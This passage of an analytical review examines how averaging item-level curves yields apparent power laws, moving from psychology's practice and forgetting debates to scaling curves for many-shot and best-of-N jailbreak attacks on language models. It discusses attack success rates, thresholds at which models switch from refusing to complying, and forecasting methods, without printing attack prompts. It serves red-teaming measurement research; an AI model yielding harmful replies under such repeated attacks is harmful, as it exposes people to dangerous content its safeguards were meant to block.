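Hutter calls his model totally unrealistic for deep learning, though he thinks it captures at least one true reason for the observed laws. The model assumes that the learner picks up features independently. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts this with data built from layers of rules. If those rules are all equally common, the error follows an S-shaped curve, dropping steeply around the amount of data at which the rules become learnable. Averaging different items gives a power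 law only if the items' own curves and the mix of rates are suitable.

### Items that follow power laws

If the items already follow power laws with the same exponent, their average follows a power law with that exponent too. Its intercept is the mean of the items' intercepts (as values of C), and its floor is the mean of their floors.

If the items follow power laws with different exponents, their average eventually falls at the rate set by the smallest exponent. Suppose two items both have a value of 1 at one shot, with exponents of 0.2 and 1. Their average is 0.365 at 10 shots, 0.204 at 100 and 0.126 at 1,000, so the local exponent over each tenfold increase in shots drops from 0.44 to 0.25 to 0.21. The curve flattens as if it were approaching a floor, although neither item has one.

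The bend is hard to see when the exponents differ only modestly between questions. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the local exponent of the average is 0.5 − 0.01·ln n, which falls only from 0.50 at one shot to 0.45 at 100. Most of the questions then have exponents between 0.3 and 0.7. Cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 27 shots with an exponent of 0.7 and more than 2,000 with an exponent of 0.3. The aggregate curve can therefore be nearly straight even when the risk differs greatly between individual questions, and even when every question follows a power law.

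These distortions come from averaging the losses themselves. When there is no floor, averaging their logarithms instead preserves both shapes. Power laws give a power law with the mean exponent, and exponentials give an exponential with the mean rate. For NLL, this means taking the logarithm of each item's NLL before averaging.

### Items that switch suddenly

The model may also switch abruptly from refusing a question to complying. Suppose each question has a threshold number of shots, and the model refuses below it and complies from then on. The ASR at n shots is then the share of questions with thresholds of at most n, so the ASR curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds.

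On this reading, Anil and colleagues' success rates for deceptive requests describe the following set of questions:

| Threshold | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| 16 shots or fewer | 5.9% |
| 17–32 | 12.5% |
| 33–64 | 18.4% |
| 65–128 | 14.5% |
| 129–205 | 21.5% |
| More than 205, or none | 27.3% |

The data don't require this reading, but it can explain any ASR curve that never falls. A power law in the share of refused questions would mean only that the thresholds follow a power law.

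An item's exponential curve can also come from averaging over sudden switches. In a single run of Hutter's model, a feature goes from unknown to known the first time it appears, and the curve is exponential only after averaging over many random training sets. Something similar could happen with shots. If a question switches as soon as the prompt contains one sufficiently relevant example, and each shot has a 5% chance of being relevant, the chance that the question has not switched after n shots is 0.95^n. Averaging over random draws of examples would then produce a smooth exponential, even though the question switches abruptly in each prompt.

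### What averaging cannot do

If every item has the same exponential curve, the average follows that curve too, however many items there are. With each shot, the average loss falls by a percentage between those for the slowest and fastest items.

The way a curve bends can rule out some kinds of mixture. On logarithmic axes, an average of pure power laws can flatten but never steepen. An average of exponentials can steepen on those axes, as the three-item example does, but neither the percentage nor the absolute amount that each shot removes can grow. If an average changes little at first and then drops quickly, some of its items must do the same or switch suddenly.

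Anil and colleagues' success rates break this limit. For requests about illegal or regulated goods, the ASR was 0.4% at 16 shots and 11.7% at 32. If the chance of refusal fell exponentially on every question, the second 16 shots could not have raised the ASR by more than the first 16 did, so the ASR at 16 shots would have been at least 5.9%. That would be about 15 harmful replies to roughly 256 questions, whereas the observed rate corresponds to one.

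Exponential item curves therefore cannot explain how the ASR rises with the number of shots, whatever the distribution of rates. For many questions, early examples must have little effect on the model's reply. The NLL curves do not show this delay, so a mixture of exponentials could still explain them.

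## The dispute in psychology over the power law of practice

Psychologists argued for decades about whether a power law describes how individuals learn or only the average across people. When people repeat a task, their response times fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Trials in these practice experiments correspond to shots in in-context attacks, and response time corresponds to loss. The psychologists' argument went further than the one about in-context attacks has so far, because researchers had each person's records and eventually fitted them one by one.

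### How the law became accepted

Studies of practice had reported power-law curves since the 1920s, but psychologists came to regard the pattern as a law after a 1981 study by the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. According to Evans and colleagues, Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on motor skills, simple perceptual and memory decisions, complex routines and problem solving. They averaged each experiment's data across participants, and a power function fitted better than an exponential in all 15.

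From then on, theories of skill had to reproduce the power law. Gordon Logan's instance theory derived it from a race between stored memories of earlier trials. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, used a different mechanism, in which each practice of an item strengthens its memory trace and each of these additions fades as t^(−d), where t is the time since that practice. Response time is a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the total strength. After n evenly spaced practices, the strength is roughly proportional to

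1^(−d) + 2^(−d) + … + n^(−d) ≈ n^(1−d) / (1−d)

so the part of the response time that practice can remove falls as a power law with exponent 1 − d.

John Anderson and his colleagues tested this on an earlier experiment with 128 rounds of practice over four days. The fitted d was 0.61, which implies an exponent of 0.39, and a power law fitted directly to the same data had an exponent of 0.41. The theory explained 98.6% of the variance and the plain power law 96.6%. The theory did better mainly because it also predicted the slow responses at the start of each day.

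The fit is impressive, but the curves were averages over participants, so they could not confirm this theory's claim that every item follows a power law in every learner. The paper mentions the objection that averaged exponentials can look like a power law, and leaves it to others to resolve.

Newell and Rosenbloom had already shown that exponentials with evenly spread rates add up to something close to a power law. They suggested that a learner might have several processes running at different speeds, with the fast ones finishing early. If the exponentials belong to processes inside one person, that person's curve has the shape of a power law. The power law is an averaging artifact only if the exponentials belong to different people or items.

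### Early warnings about group curves

Murray Sidman warned in 1952 that a group's curve need not have the same form as its members' curves. Suppose ten learners each take 10 seconds per trial until they discover a trick that cuts the time to 2 seconds, and one more learner discovers it on each trial. The average falls in a straight line by 0.8 seconds per trial, although nobody improves gradually. The textbook chapter *Combining information from multiple participants* makes the same point with 100 simulated learners who start improving on different trials and whose average curve describes none of them accurately.

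William Estes showed in 1956 that the average of individual curves has the same form as those curves, with averaged parameters, if the formula is linear in the parameters that differ between people. The formula A − B·log n is linear in A and B, so the average of several logarithmic curves is also logarithmic. An exponential C·e^(−rn) is linear in C but not in r, so averaging preserves its form if people differ only in their starting points, but not if they differ in their rates. Likewise, averaging power laws with different exponents does not produce a power law.

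Estes still saw a use for group curves. A theory about individuals also predicts what the group curve should look like, and group data can contradict that prediction. He warned against inferring the shape of individual curves from the shape of their average.

*How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends this work to several distributions of learning rates. It proves that logarithmic curves keep their shape when averaged, and shows that power functions tend to average to a "log power function". For gamma-distributed exponents, the formula follows from the gamma calculation for exponentials. Because n^(−α) equals e^(−α·ln n), we can replace n with ln n in that calculation, which gives an average of the form (1 + ln n/c)^(−a). If the exponents have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then a = 4 and c = 8, and the local exponent falls from 0.50 at one trial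 to 0.32 at a hundred.

### How different the forgetting curves had to be

Psychologists began to dispute the averaging problem in 1997, in research on forgetting rather than practice. John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen had reported in 1991 that memory declines as a power function of time for people recalling words, people recognizing faces and pigeons matching a sample after a delay. Richard Anderson and Ryan Tweney replied that averaging might have produced the power law. The table shows one of their examples, with two exponential forgetting curves that lose 5% and 95% of what remains at each step.

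| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Fit of power law (R²) | Fit of exponential (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forgetting | 95.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fast forgetting | 75.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 85.0 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean | 84.4 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

R² is the share of variance that a formula explains. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. Averaging exponential curves with the geometric mean preserves their exponential shape, whereas the arithmetic mean makes a power law appear to fit better.

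The two curves in this example are extremely different. When Anderson and Tweney averaged curves that lost 40% and 25% per step, the exponential still fitted slightly better than the power law, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.98. They also simulated 100 experiments, each with 20 people whose forgetting rates had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The power law fitted the averaged curve better in only 5 of them. They concluded that averaging causes serious trouble only when the rates differ greatly and systematically.

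Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, found that the power law became the better fit much more easily. They simulated 20 learning episodes, drawing rates from a gamma distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean. The power law fitted the average better as soon as the average included more than a few people.

The difference in the spread of rates probably explains much of this disagreement. Gamma-distributed rates with Anderson and Tweney's mean and standard deviation would give an average curve of (1 + t/20)^(−4). Its local exponent rises from 0.2 to 2 over 20 time steps, so the curve is far from straight on logarithmic axes. Murre and Chessa's rates give an average curve of 1/(1 + t), whose local exponent rises only from 0.5 to 0.95. Anderson and Tweney also took logarithms before fitting the formulas, while Murre and Chessa did not.

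Murre and Chessa also proved that two other distributions of learners' rates lead to power laws after enough trials. One spreads the rates evenly between zero and a maximum, and the other is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. Both give an exponent of 1 because they have a moderate share of learners with rates near zero. If a selection test removes everyone below a certain rate, the average eventually becomes exponential again.

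Exponents well below 1 require many more slow learners. This matters for attacks because the NLL curves for harmful answers have exponents below 0.1. In a gamma mixture with α = 0.08 and n_c = 1, about a third of the items would have rates below one in a million. Those items would hardly change in any prompt that fits in a current model's context window, so in practice they would form a floor.

In 2000, Jay Myung, Cheongtag Kim and Mark Pitt explained geometrically why averages tend towards power laws. A curve that starts at 1 can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values after one step and after two. Exponentials lie on the parabola y = x². The average of two of them, (0.9, 0.81) and (0.1, 0.01), is (0.5, 0.41), which is above the parabola. Power laws of the form (1 + t)^(−b) also lie above it. The one that equals 0.5 after one step is 0.33 after two, compared with 0.25 for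 the exponential.

Noise can have a similar effect. Anderson and Tweney added random error to each simulated score and discarded scores below zero, since memory scores can't be negative. Discarding them raised the average at late times, when true scores were close to zero. The power law never fit best at the lowest noise level, but it fit best in 194 of 200 simulated experiments at the highest. The simulated people differed no more than before, so a spurious power law does not require a wide range of learners.

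### The reply, and the limits of geometric averaging

Wixted and Ebbesen answered in the same year. They agreed that researchers should watch for averaging artifacts, but their conclusions were the same with arithmetic and geometric averages, and the quality of the fits hardly changed. They also fitted each subject's data separately, and the power function described individual forgetting much better than the exponential did.

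This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because if every subject had forgotten exponentially towards zero, with only the rate differing, the geometric average would have been exponential. The individual fits are even stronger evidence because they involve no averaging over subjects.

Fitting each subject separately removes the differences between people, but each subject's curve still combines many words or faces. Some are easy to remember and others are forgotten almost immediately, so a person who forgets each item exponentially can have a power-law curve overall. Murre and Chessa point out that the same applies to a single student who learns words of unequal difficulty, and that the argument could extend to the features that make up a single item.

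Geometric averaging is also an incomplete remedy. It preserves exponentials and power laws only when they fall towards zero. Suppose two learners start at 10 seconds and approach a floor of 1 second exponentially, at rates of 0.5 and 0.05 per trial. The part of their geometric mean above the floor falls by 82% in the first ten trials and by 33% in the next ten. An exponential would fall by the same percentage both times. Subtracting each learner's floor first would solve this problem, but the floors are seldom known. A single score of zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero.

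Anderson and Tweney reanalysed published short-term memory experiments, and in one case the better-fitting formula depended on the type of average. In Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood's 1962 experiment, the exponential fitted the geometric average slightly better (0.99 against 0.97), but the power law fitted the arithmetic average clearly better (0.99 against 0.92). The curves being averaged came from the first, second and third trials, and people forget faster on later trials because earlier material interferes. In the other data sets, the same formula fitted both averages better.

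The dispute over forgetting is less settled than the one over practice. In 2011 Lee Averell and Andrew Heathcote tested memory at intervals from one minute to 28 days, with more observations per person than earlier studies. An exponential fitted the individual data best, but a Bayesian comparison that allowed for how well each formula can imitate the other favoured a power function. Both formulas needed a nonzero floor, because people still remembered some of the material after four weeks.

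### Practice curves, one series at a time

Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort had already run the corresponding check on practice data in 2000. They fitted power and exponential functions to 40 data sets containing 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. A series was one person's record in one condition, and in some experiments a condition was a single item. The exponential function fitted better in all the unaveraged data sets, and averaging improved the power function's fit relative to the exponential's.

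According to Evans and colleagues, the exponential fit better than the power law for most participants and conditions across 17 data sets. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort therefore proposed replacing the power law with an exponential law of practice. The power law did fit better in all 15 of Newell and Rosenbloom's comparisons, but this showed how consistently averages follow a power law, not how individuals learn.

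In 2003, Brown and Heathcote ran further simulations of averaging across and within participants. According to Murre and Chessa, Brown and Heathcote found that a mix of high and low learning rates makes spurious power laws more likely. Averaging one person's neighbouring trials is much safer, provided the underlying curve is smooth. If a researcher groups an exponential series into blocks of ten trials, each block mean is a constant fraction of the previous one, so the block means are exponential too.

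#### The floor

People cannot respond in zero time, so a practice curve needs a floor. Heathcote and Mewhort noted in 1995 that most researchers left it out when they fitted power functions, and that exponentials might fit better if it was included. Omitting the floor can make a power law fit exponential data better than an exponential does, even without averaging. For example, the exponential 1 + 4·e^(−0.1n) has values of 4.6, 4.0, 2.5, 1.2 and 1.0 after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. A power law without a floor, fitted to these values as a straight line on logarithmic axes, has an R² of 0.95, while an exponential without a floor has an R² of only 0.69 because it cannot level off at 1.

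Newell and Rosenbloom also proposed a power law with an extra parameter P for practice before the experiment began:

K + B(n + P)^(−α)

This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues later fitted as a function of the number of shots. Factoring out P^(−α) gives K + B·P^(−α)·(1 + n/P)^(−α), so P corresponds to n_c. In psychology, P represents experience a person brings to the task. For a language model, it might represent a tendency acquired in training, although the formula alone does not justify that interpretation.

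The extra parameter makes this formula flexible enough to be nearly exponential when P and α are both large. For example, (1 + n/200)^(−20) is 0.377 after ten trials, whereas e^(−0.1n) is 0.368. A good fit of the bounded power law is therefore weak evidence against an exponential unless the data rule out large values of P and α.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found that this formula fitted worse than their own, which multiplies an exponential by a power law and adds a floor. Evans and colleagues later found that the version with P did worse than a power law with a delay parameter in every data set.

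#### Flexibility

A formula can also fit better than another with the same number of parameters because it is more flexible. Myung and Pitt had shown that flexibility depends on a formula's mathematical form as well as its number of parameters. In Averell and Heathcote's forgetting study, exponentials were more flexible than power functions when both had a floor, and less flexible when neither did.

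This seriously challenged the result from 2000, because that comparison had included a floor, so the exponential might have won by fitting noise. Common corrections such as the Akaike information criterion cannot correct for this advantage, because they penalise a formula for each parameter and both formulas get the same penalty.

### Steps and delays

Power functions and exponentials with a floor both imply that improvement is fastest at the start and slows smoothly, but many learners don't follow this pattern. In the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, Stephan Lewandowsky describes a 2015 study by Yoni Donner and Joseph Hardy of about 25,000 users of an online training platform. Each had completed more than 500 trials on one of several tasks, such as judging whether a symbol matched the previous one or listing words that begin with three given letters.

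The group averages followed the power law closely on all four tasks. But a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individuals, depending on the task. The others had one or more breakpoints where their performance changed abruptly, perhaps because they found a better strategy. Donner and Hardy described these learners with separate power laws joined at up to three breakpoints.

This finding required long records, because a smooth curve often fits a short, noisy series as well as a stepped one does, even if the learner did change strategy. The study also complicates the idea that a power-law average is always made up of exponential individual curves. Here the individual curves consisted of power-law pieces, and averaging concealed the breaks between them.

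#### The delayed exponential

Evans and colleagues returned in 2018 to 17 of the data sets from the 2000 survey, with a formula that allows for slow improvement at the start. Their delayed exponential is

K + B · (τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rn))

where τ is the delay parameter and r is the learning rate. With τ = 0 it is an ordinary exponential. The table shows the part above the floor, starting at 1, for r = 0.1.

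| Trials | Exponential (τ = 0) | Delayed exponential (τ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

At first the delayed curve falls by only about 0.5% per trial. This percentage then rises toward that of the ordinary exponential. No mixture of ordinary exponentials can produce such a delay.

The researchers also built a delayed power law, with n^r in place of e^(rn). They fitted each formula with a hierarchical model that gave every person separate parameters in each condition, counting every test item as its own condition. The model assumed that people's parameters came from a common distribution, so group data could stabilize the estimate for a person with few trials. Unlike averaging, this does not force the individual curves into one shape.

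They also modelled the variation in response times. Earlier least-squares fits had given too much weight to the first trials, where response times vary most. They compared the formulas by estimating how well each would predict an observation left out of the fit. This criterion penalises all flexibility, including flexibility that comes from a formula's shape.

The delayed exponential was preferred in 11 of the 17 data sets, the ordinary exponential in four, the delayed power law in two and the standard power law in none. The evidence for a delay was strong in nine of the 11. Both data sets that favoured the delayed power law were on mental arithmetic, and one of those results was inconclusive. Flexibility alone evidently does not explain the exponential's success in 2000.

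The estimates for one participant show why the choice between an exponential and a power law matters outside the range of the data. Both curves were fitted to the same trials, in which the participant produced a complex sequence of key presses. The exponential put the median response time at 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after extensive practice. The power law put these times at 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, but nobody can complete such a sequence in a tenth of a second.

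Even the delayed exponential failed on an eighteenth data set, from Timothy Rickard's experiments with difficult alphabet arithmetic, in which participants checked, for example, whether counting nine letters on from F gives O. About 71% of the series contained a sharp transition from calculating the answer to remembering it, but in about half of all series people sometimes went back to calculating after they had learned to remember. The delayed exponential predicted the data better than the three other formulas, but Evans and colleagues checked the distribution of errors and concluded that their formula was still inadequate for this data set.

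There is strong evidence that the power law of practice was mostly a product of averaging. The evidence comes from individual records across many tasks, and the result held when the formulas were compared more fairly. But this evidence does not establish a universal exponential law, as mental arithmetic and Rickard's data show.

### What carries over to shots

Research on many-shot attacks is roughly where research on practice was in 1981. The power law fits several tasks and models and can be derived from simple theories, but the published curves are averages. Newell and Rosenbloom had similar evidence for practice, so more averaged data sets would do little to settle whether the law is an averaging artifact. Fitting curves to individual questions would be more informative, and a hierarchical model suits this because each question may have only a few noisy measurements.

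The remedies from psychology apply better to NLL than to success rates. NLLs are always positive, so a researcher can take their geometric mean. This would largely keep the shape of the item curves on the yes/no personality tests, where NLL falls close to zero, but not on long harmful answers, where several hundred units of NLL may never disappear. The geometric mean fails completely for success rates based on one response per question, because every question then scores 0 or 1.

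Noise would also affect the two measures differently. Computing the probability that a model assigns to a fixed answer after a fixed prompt involves no sampling, so NLL does not have the kind of measurement error that Anderson and Tweney simulated. NLL still varies with the choice of examples, while a success rate varies with both the examples and the sampled responses.

The delayed exponential is also worth considering as the curve for individual questions. A delay on each question could explain why Claude 2.0's success rates rise slowly at first, but so could sudden switches at different numbers of shots. Donner and Hardy's results are a reason to take switches seriously even when the averaged curve is smooth.

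The analogy between human practice and shot data is weakest in the source of variation. The dispute over practice was largely about averaging fast learners with slow ones. In shot data, one model with fixed weights is given different questions, so slow learners cannot stretch out the curve. The closer parallel is Murre and Chessa's single student with words of unequal difficulty. Differences in people's learning speed therefore don't show how much questions differ for a model, and the exponential curves of human learners are no evidence that a model's curves are exponential. But a model has an advantage as an experimental subject because a researcher can return it to the same starting state and give it the same question after as many different sets of examples as needed, whereas a person who has practised a task cannot start again as a beginner.

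## Repeated attempts, where averaging explains the curve

Curves that count attempts instead of shots can also follow power laws, and researchers know why. Repeated attempts on the same item are independent and have the same chance of success, so the chance that they all fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A power law can therefore only come from averaging over items. Researchers still disagree about how difficulty varies across items, and about whether the average is a true power law or only resembles one over the range they have tested.

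### Two findings from 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in several mathematics and programming sets. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On 128 problems from the mathematics set MATH, the small model Pythia-160M had a coverage of 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The negative logarithm of coverage fell from 5.9 to 0.56. For most models and tasks, it was close to a power law in the number of attempts k:

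−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for attacks. They repeatedly tried 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, randomly varying the request each time. The ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of −log(ASR) against the logarithm of the number of attempts, leaving out the first five points. The slopes were similar for many models, but the intercepts varied a lot.

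Schaeffer and colleagues refitted both data sets. The exponent b rose with model size from 0.19 to 0.37 across seven Pythia models on MATH, and ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across six commercial models on the harmful requests. With an exponent of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves −log(ASR).

Several results did not follow a power law. Llama-3-8B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of 130 problems that require computer-checkable proofs. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems with 10,000 attempts each, so they had no curve to fit. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the answer key was wrong for one of the 128 problems tested, so Llama-3-70B-Instruct's failure rate could not fall below about 0.8%.

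In the attack data, the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downwards, meaning ASR rose faster than the power law implies. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large numbers of attempts, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to their manual review. Testing on a request stopped once the automated judge flagged a reply as harmful. If a reviewer later rejected that judgement, the request counted as a failure even though it had not received its full number of attempts.

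### Why each item falls exponentially

After k independent attempts, an item with a success rate of p per attempt has a failure rate of (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, but the published curves show the negative logarithm of the success rate instead. For small x, −log(1 − x) is close to x, so once failure has become unlikely,

−log(1 − (1 − p)^k) ≈ (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that all attempts fail is 0.90 after 10 attempts, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. The negative logarithm of the success rate at the same points is 2.3, 0.46 and 0.007. The two measures differ greatly after 10 attempts but agree closely after 500, where both fall exponentially.

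The exponential decline that Schaeffer and colleagues found on individual items is weaker evidence than it looks because of how they estimated the curves. If an item had c successes in n attempts, the standard estimate of the failure rate after k attempts is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success:

(number of ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts)

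This estimate depends only on c and n. It falls almost exponentially when k is much smaller than n, even if all the successes came at the end of the run, so the plots could hardly have looked different. The real reason to accept the exponential is that the experiment starts the model afresh on every attempt, with no memory of earlier ones.

### The share of very hard items

After k attempts, most items with p well above 1/k have had a success, and most items with p well below 1/k have not. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of items with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to (1/k)^b, the average failure rate falls as a power law in k with exponent b.

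Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Consider the density of single-attempt success rates, which describes how common each value of p is among the items. For large k, −log of the average success rate follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. (The "only if" part needs some mild regularity conditions.) When the density is C·p^(b−1) near zero, the calculation is the gamma integral for mixtures of exponentials again:

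∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C · ∫ e^(−kp) · p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

With b = 0.3, the share of items with a success rate below x is proportional to x^0.3. Half of the items with rates below one in a thousand therefore have rates below one in ten thousand, half of those have rates below one in a hundred thousand, and so on.

#### Llama 3 8B

The theorem accounts for the most striking exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request succeeded at least once within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so the model had no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the decline. Its individual requests still followed exponentials, as they did for the other models.

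The explanation is convincing, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. Hughes and colleagues report an ASR of 94% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after correcting the results by hand, so the complete success was probably based on the automated judge's uncorrected labels. If the judge wrongly marked attacks on some of the last requests as successful, the true tail may be longer than the measured one.

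#### Estimating the tail directly

The theorem also suggests that a researcher can estimate the exponent by fitting a distribution to the items' single-attempt success rates and calculating the aggregate curve from it, instead of fitting a line to the curve. The main difficulty is items with no successes. After 1,000 attempts without a success, an item's success rate is probably below about 0.001, but it could be 0.0005 or a millionth. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many items fall below this limit and choose a distribution that puts the same share of items there.

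On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the line fit's. The line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. On the real data, the two methods agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less well for the attacks.

The difference probably comes from how the attack data were collected. Hughes and colleagues drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped after a success, which inflates the estimated success rates. If an item's true rate is one in a thousand and every batch is completed, successes divided by attempts will average about three in a thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose a correction, but they consider it secondary because it does not affect the theorem.

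The theorem gives the condition for a power law but doesn't explain why real test sets meet it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to take an interest in a data set that shows a clean power law. If the second suggestion is right, power laws are less common than they appear from published examples.

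### Beta or log-normal

The theorem concerns rates close to zero, where data are scarcest. Two papers from 2026 make different assumptions about these rates and reach different conclusions about the curve.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero this is roughly proportional to p^(α−1), so the theorem's condition holds and the exponent is fixed at α. The table shows the average for α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the paper uses in a simulation.

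| Attempts | Average failure rate | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

The local exponent of the failure rate rises from 0.19 over the first tenfold step to 0.40 over the last. The local exponent of −log(ASR) stays between 0.41 and 0.47, so −log(ASR) looks like a power law much sooner, though it slightly overstates the exponent.

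To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues run n attempts on each request, estimate α from the numbers of successes, and extend the curve from the last measured point:

ASR after N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

Multiplying the example's failure rate of 0.26 at 100 attempts by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, gives 0.11 at 1,000 attempts. Across several attacks and models, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues note that α and β describe the chosen set of requests and may change if the set changes.

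Their results also show why the exponent matters as much as the starting point. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but a higher ASR by the fifteenth.

#### The case for a drifting exponent

Marco Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent. In his model, each request has a barrier, −log p, and the barriers are normally distributed across requests, so the success rates p are log-normal. A log-normal density falls towards zero faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, so it cannot satisfy the theorem's condition.

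In his fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so about 45% of requests have success rates below one in a hundred, 8% below one in a thousand and 0.3% below one in ten thousand. Lowering the threshold from one in a hundred to one in a thousand leaves about a sixth of the requests, and lowering it tenfold again leaves about a twenty-fifth of those. Under a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.4, each tenfold reduction would leave 40%. The local exponent of the failure rate in Biroli's formula therefore rises from about 0.2 at 10 attempts to 0.5 at 100, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000.

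Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to their internal representations of each request. The forecasts used the two Qwen Instruct models and 400 AdvBench requests. He drew 100 noisy variations of each request and 300 replies to each variation, fitted the statistical model, and compared its forecast with a separate run of 10,000 variations. The measured local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without settling at a constant value.

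The early part of this drift is weak evidence against a Beta distribution. Biroli measures the exponent of the failure rate, and this exponent starts low under any distribution if most first attempts fail. The table shows this for the Beta distribution. The continued rise is much harder to reconcile with a fixed exponent below 1.

#### Comparing the forecasts

| Source | Assumption | Fitted on | Forecast to | Average error |
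|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, text attacks | Power law in −log(ASR) | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 | 4.4 percentage points of ASR |
| Feng and colleagues | Beta | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 1.66 percentage points of ASR |
| Biroli | Log-normal | 100 variations, 300 replies to each | 10,000 variations | 0.09 in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate |

An error of 0.09 on Biroli's scale means the forecast failure rate was off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model, which he also fitted to his data, had errors of 0.22 and 0.29 on the two Qwen models, or factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The log-normal model also did better on requests he had left out of the fit.

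Errors in percentage points can't be compared directly with logarithmic errors. If the true failure rate is 2%, overestimating it by 1.66 points nearly doubles it, a logarithmic error of 0.26. If the true rate is 30%, the same overestimate is a logarithmic error of only 0.02. So a Beta model can forecast ASR well up to 1,000 attempts and still be wrong about the few requests for which the attack keeps failing.

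Biroli's direct comparison favours the log-normal, but it has weaknesses. His forecast extends the number of variations a hundredfold, but the fit used 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the run it was meant to predict. Replies to the same variation carry less information than replies to new ones, but they still provide a lot of information about hard requests. Feng and colleagues had only 100 attempts per request.

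The smaller Qwen model also provides little evidence about the tail. Its two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and separated only where the failure rate was below one in a thousand, which is less than half a request out of 400. The larger model provides better evidence because its forecasts separated within a few hundred attempts, when more requests were still failing.

Finally, Biroli established the bell-curve shape using only requests with at least three successes, because he could not fit the others individually. The direct evidence for the shape therefore leaves out the hardest requests, which are the ones in dispute, although he included them when estimating the model's parameters.

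The earlier attack data offer some support for a drifting exponent. A fixed exponent in the failure rate makes −log(ASR) flatten slightly at the end, as in the Beta example, but the curve for GPT-4o bent the other way. Hughes and colleagues also found that their forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. Either a log-normal tail or a test set that is running out of hard requests would produce both effects.

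### A crossover to exponential decline

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a change of law when an attacker adds a text string designed to weaken the model's safeguards. Without such a string, or with a weak one, the failure rate fell as a power law. With a strong one it fell as

C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

The local exponent of this curve is ν + μk. With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.001, it is 0.41 at 10 attempts, 0.5 at 100, 1.4 at 1,000 and 10.4 at 10,000. The curve looks like a power law up to a few hundred attempts, after which the exponential factor dominates.

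Halder and colleagues derive the formula from the requests on which the model is safest. If the chance of a safe reply can come arbitrarily close to 1, μ is zero and the result is a pure power law, provided the number of such requests shrinks as a power near that limit. If the chance of a safe reply never exceeds some maximum below 1, μ is minus the logarithm of that maximum. Every request then has at least some minimum chance of a harmful reply on each attempt, so the share of requests that have drawn only safe replies eventually falls exponentially. This extends the result of Schaeffer and colleagues to distributions in which the chance of a harmful reply stays above a positive minimum.

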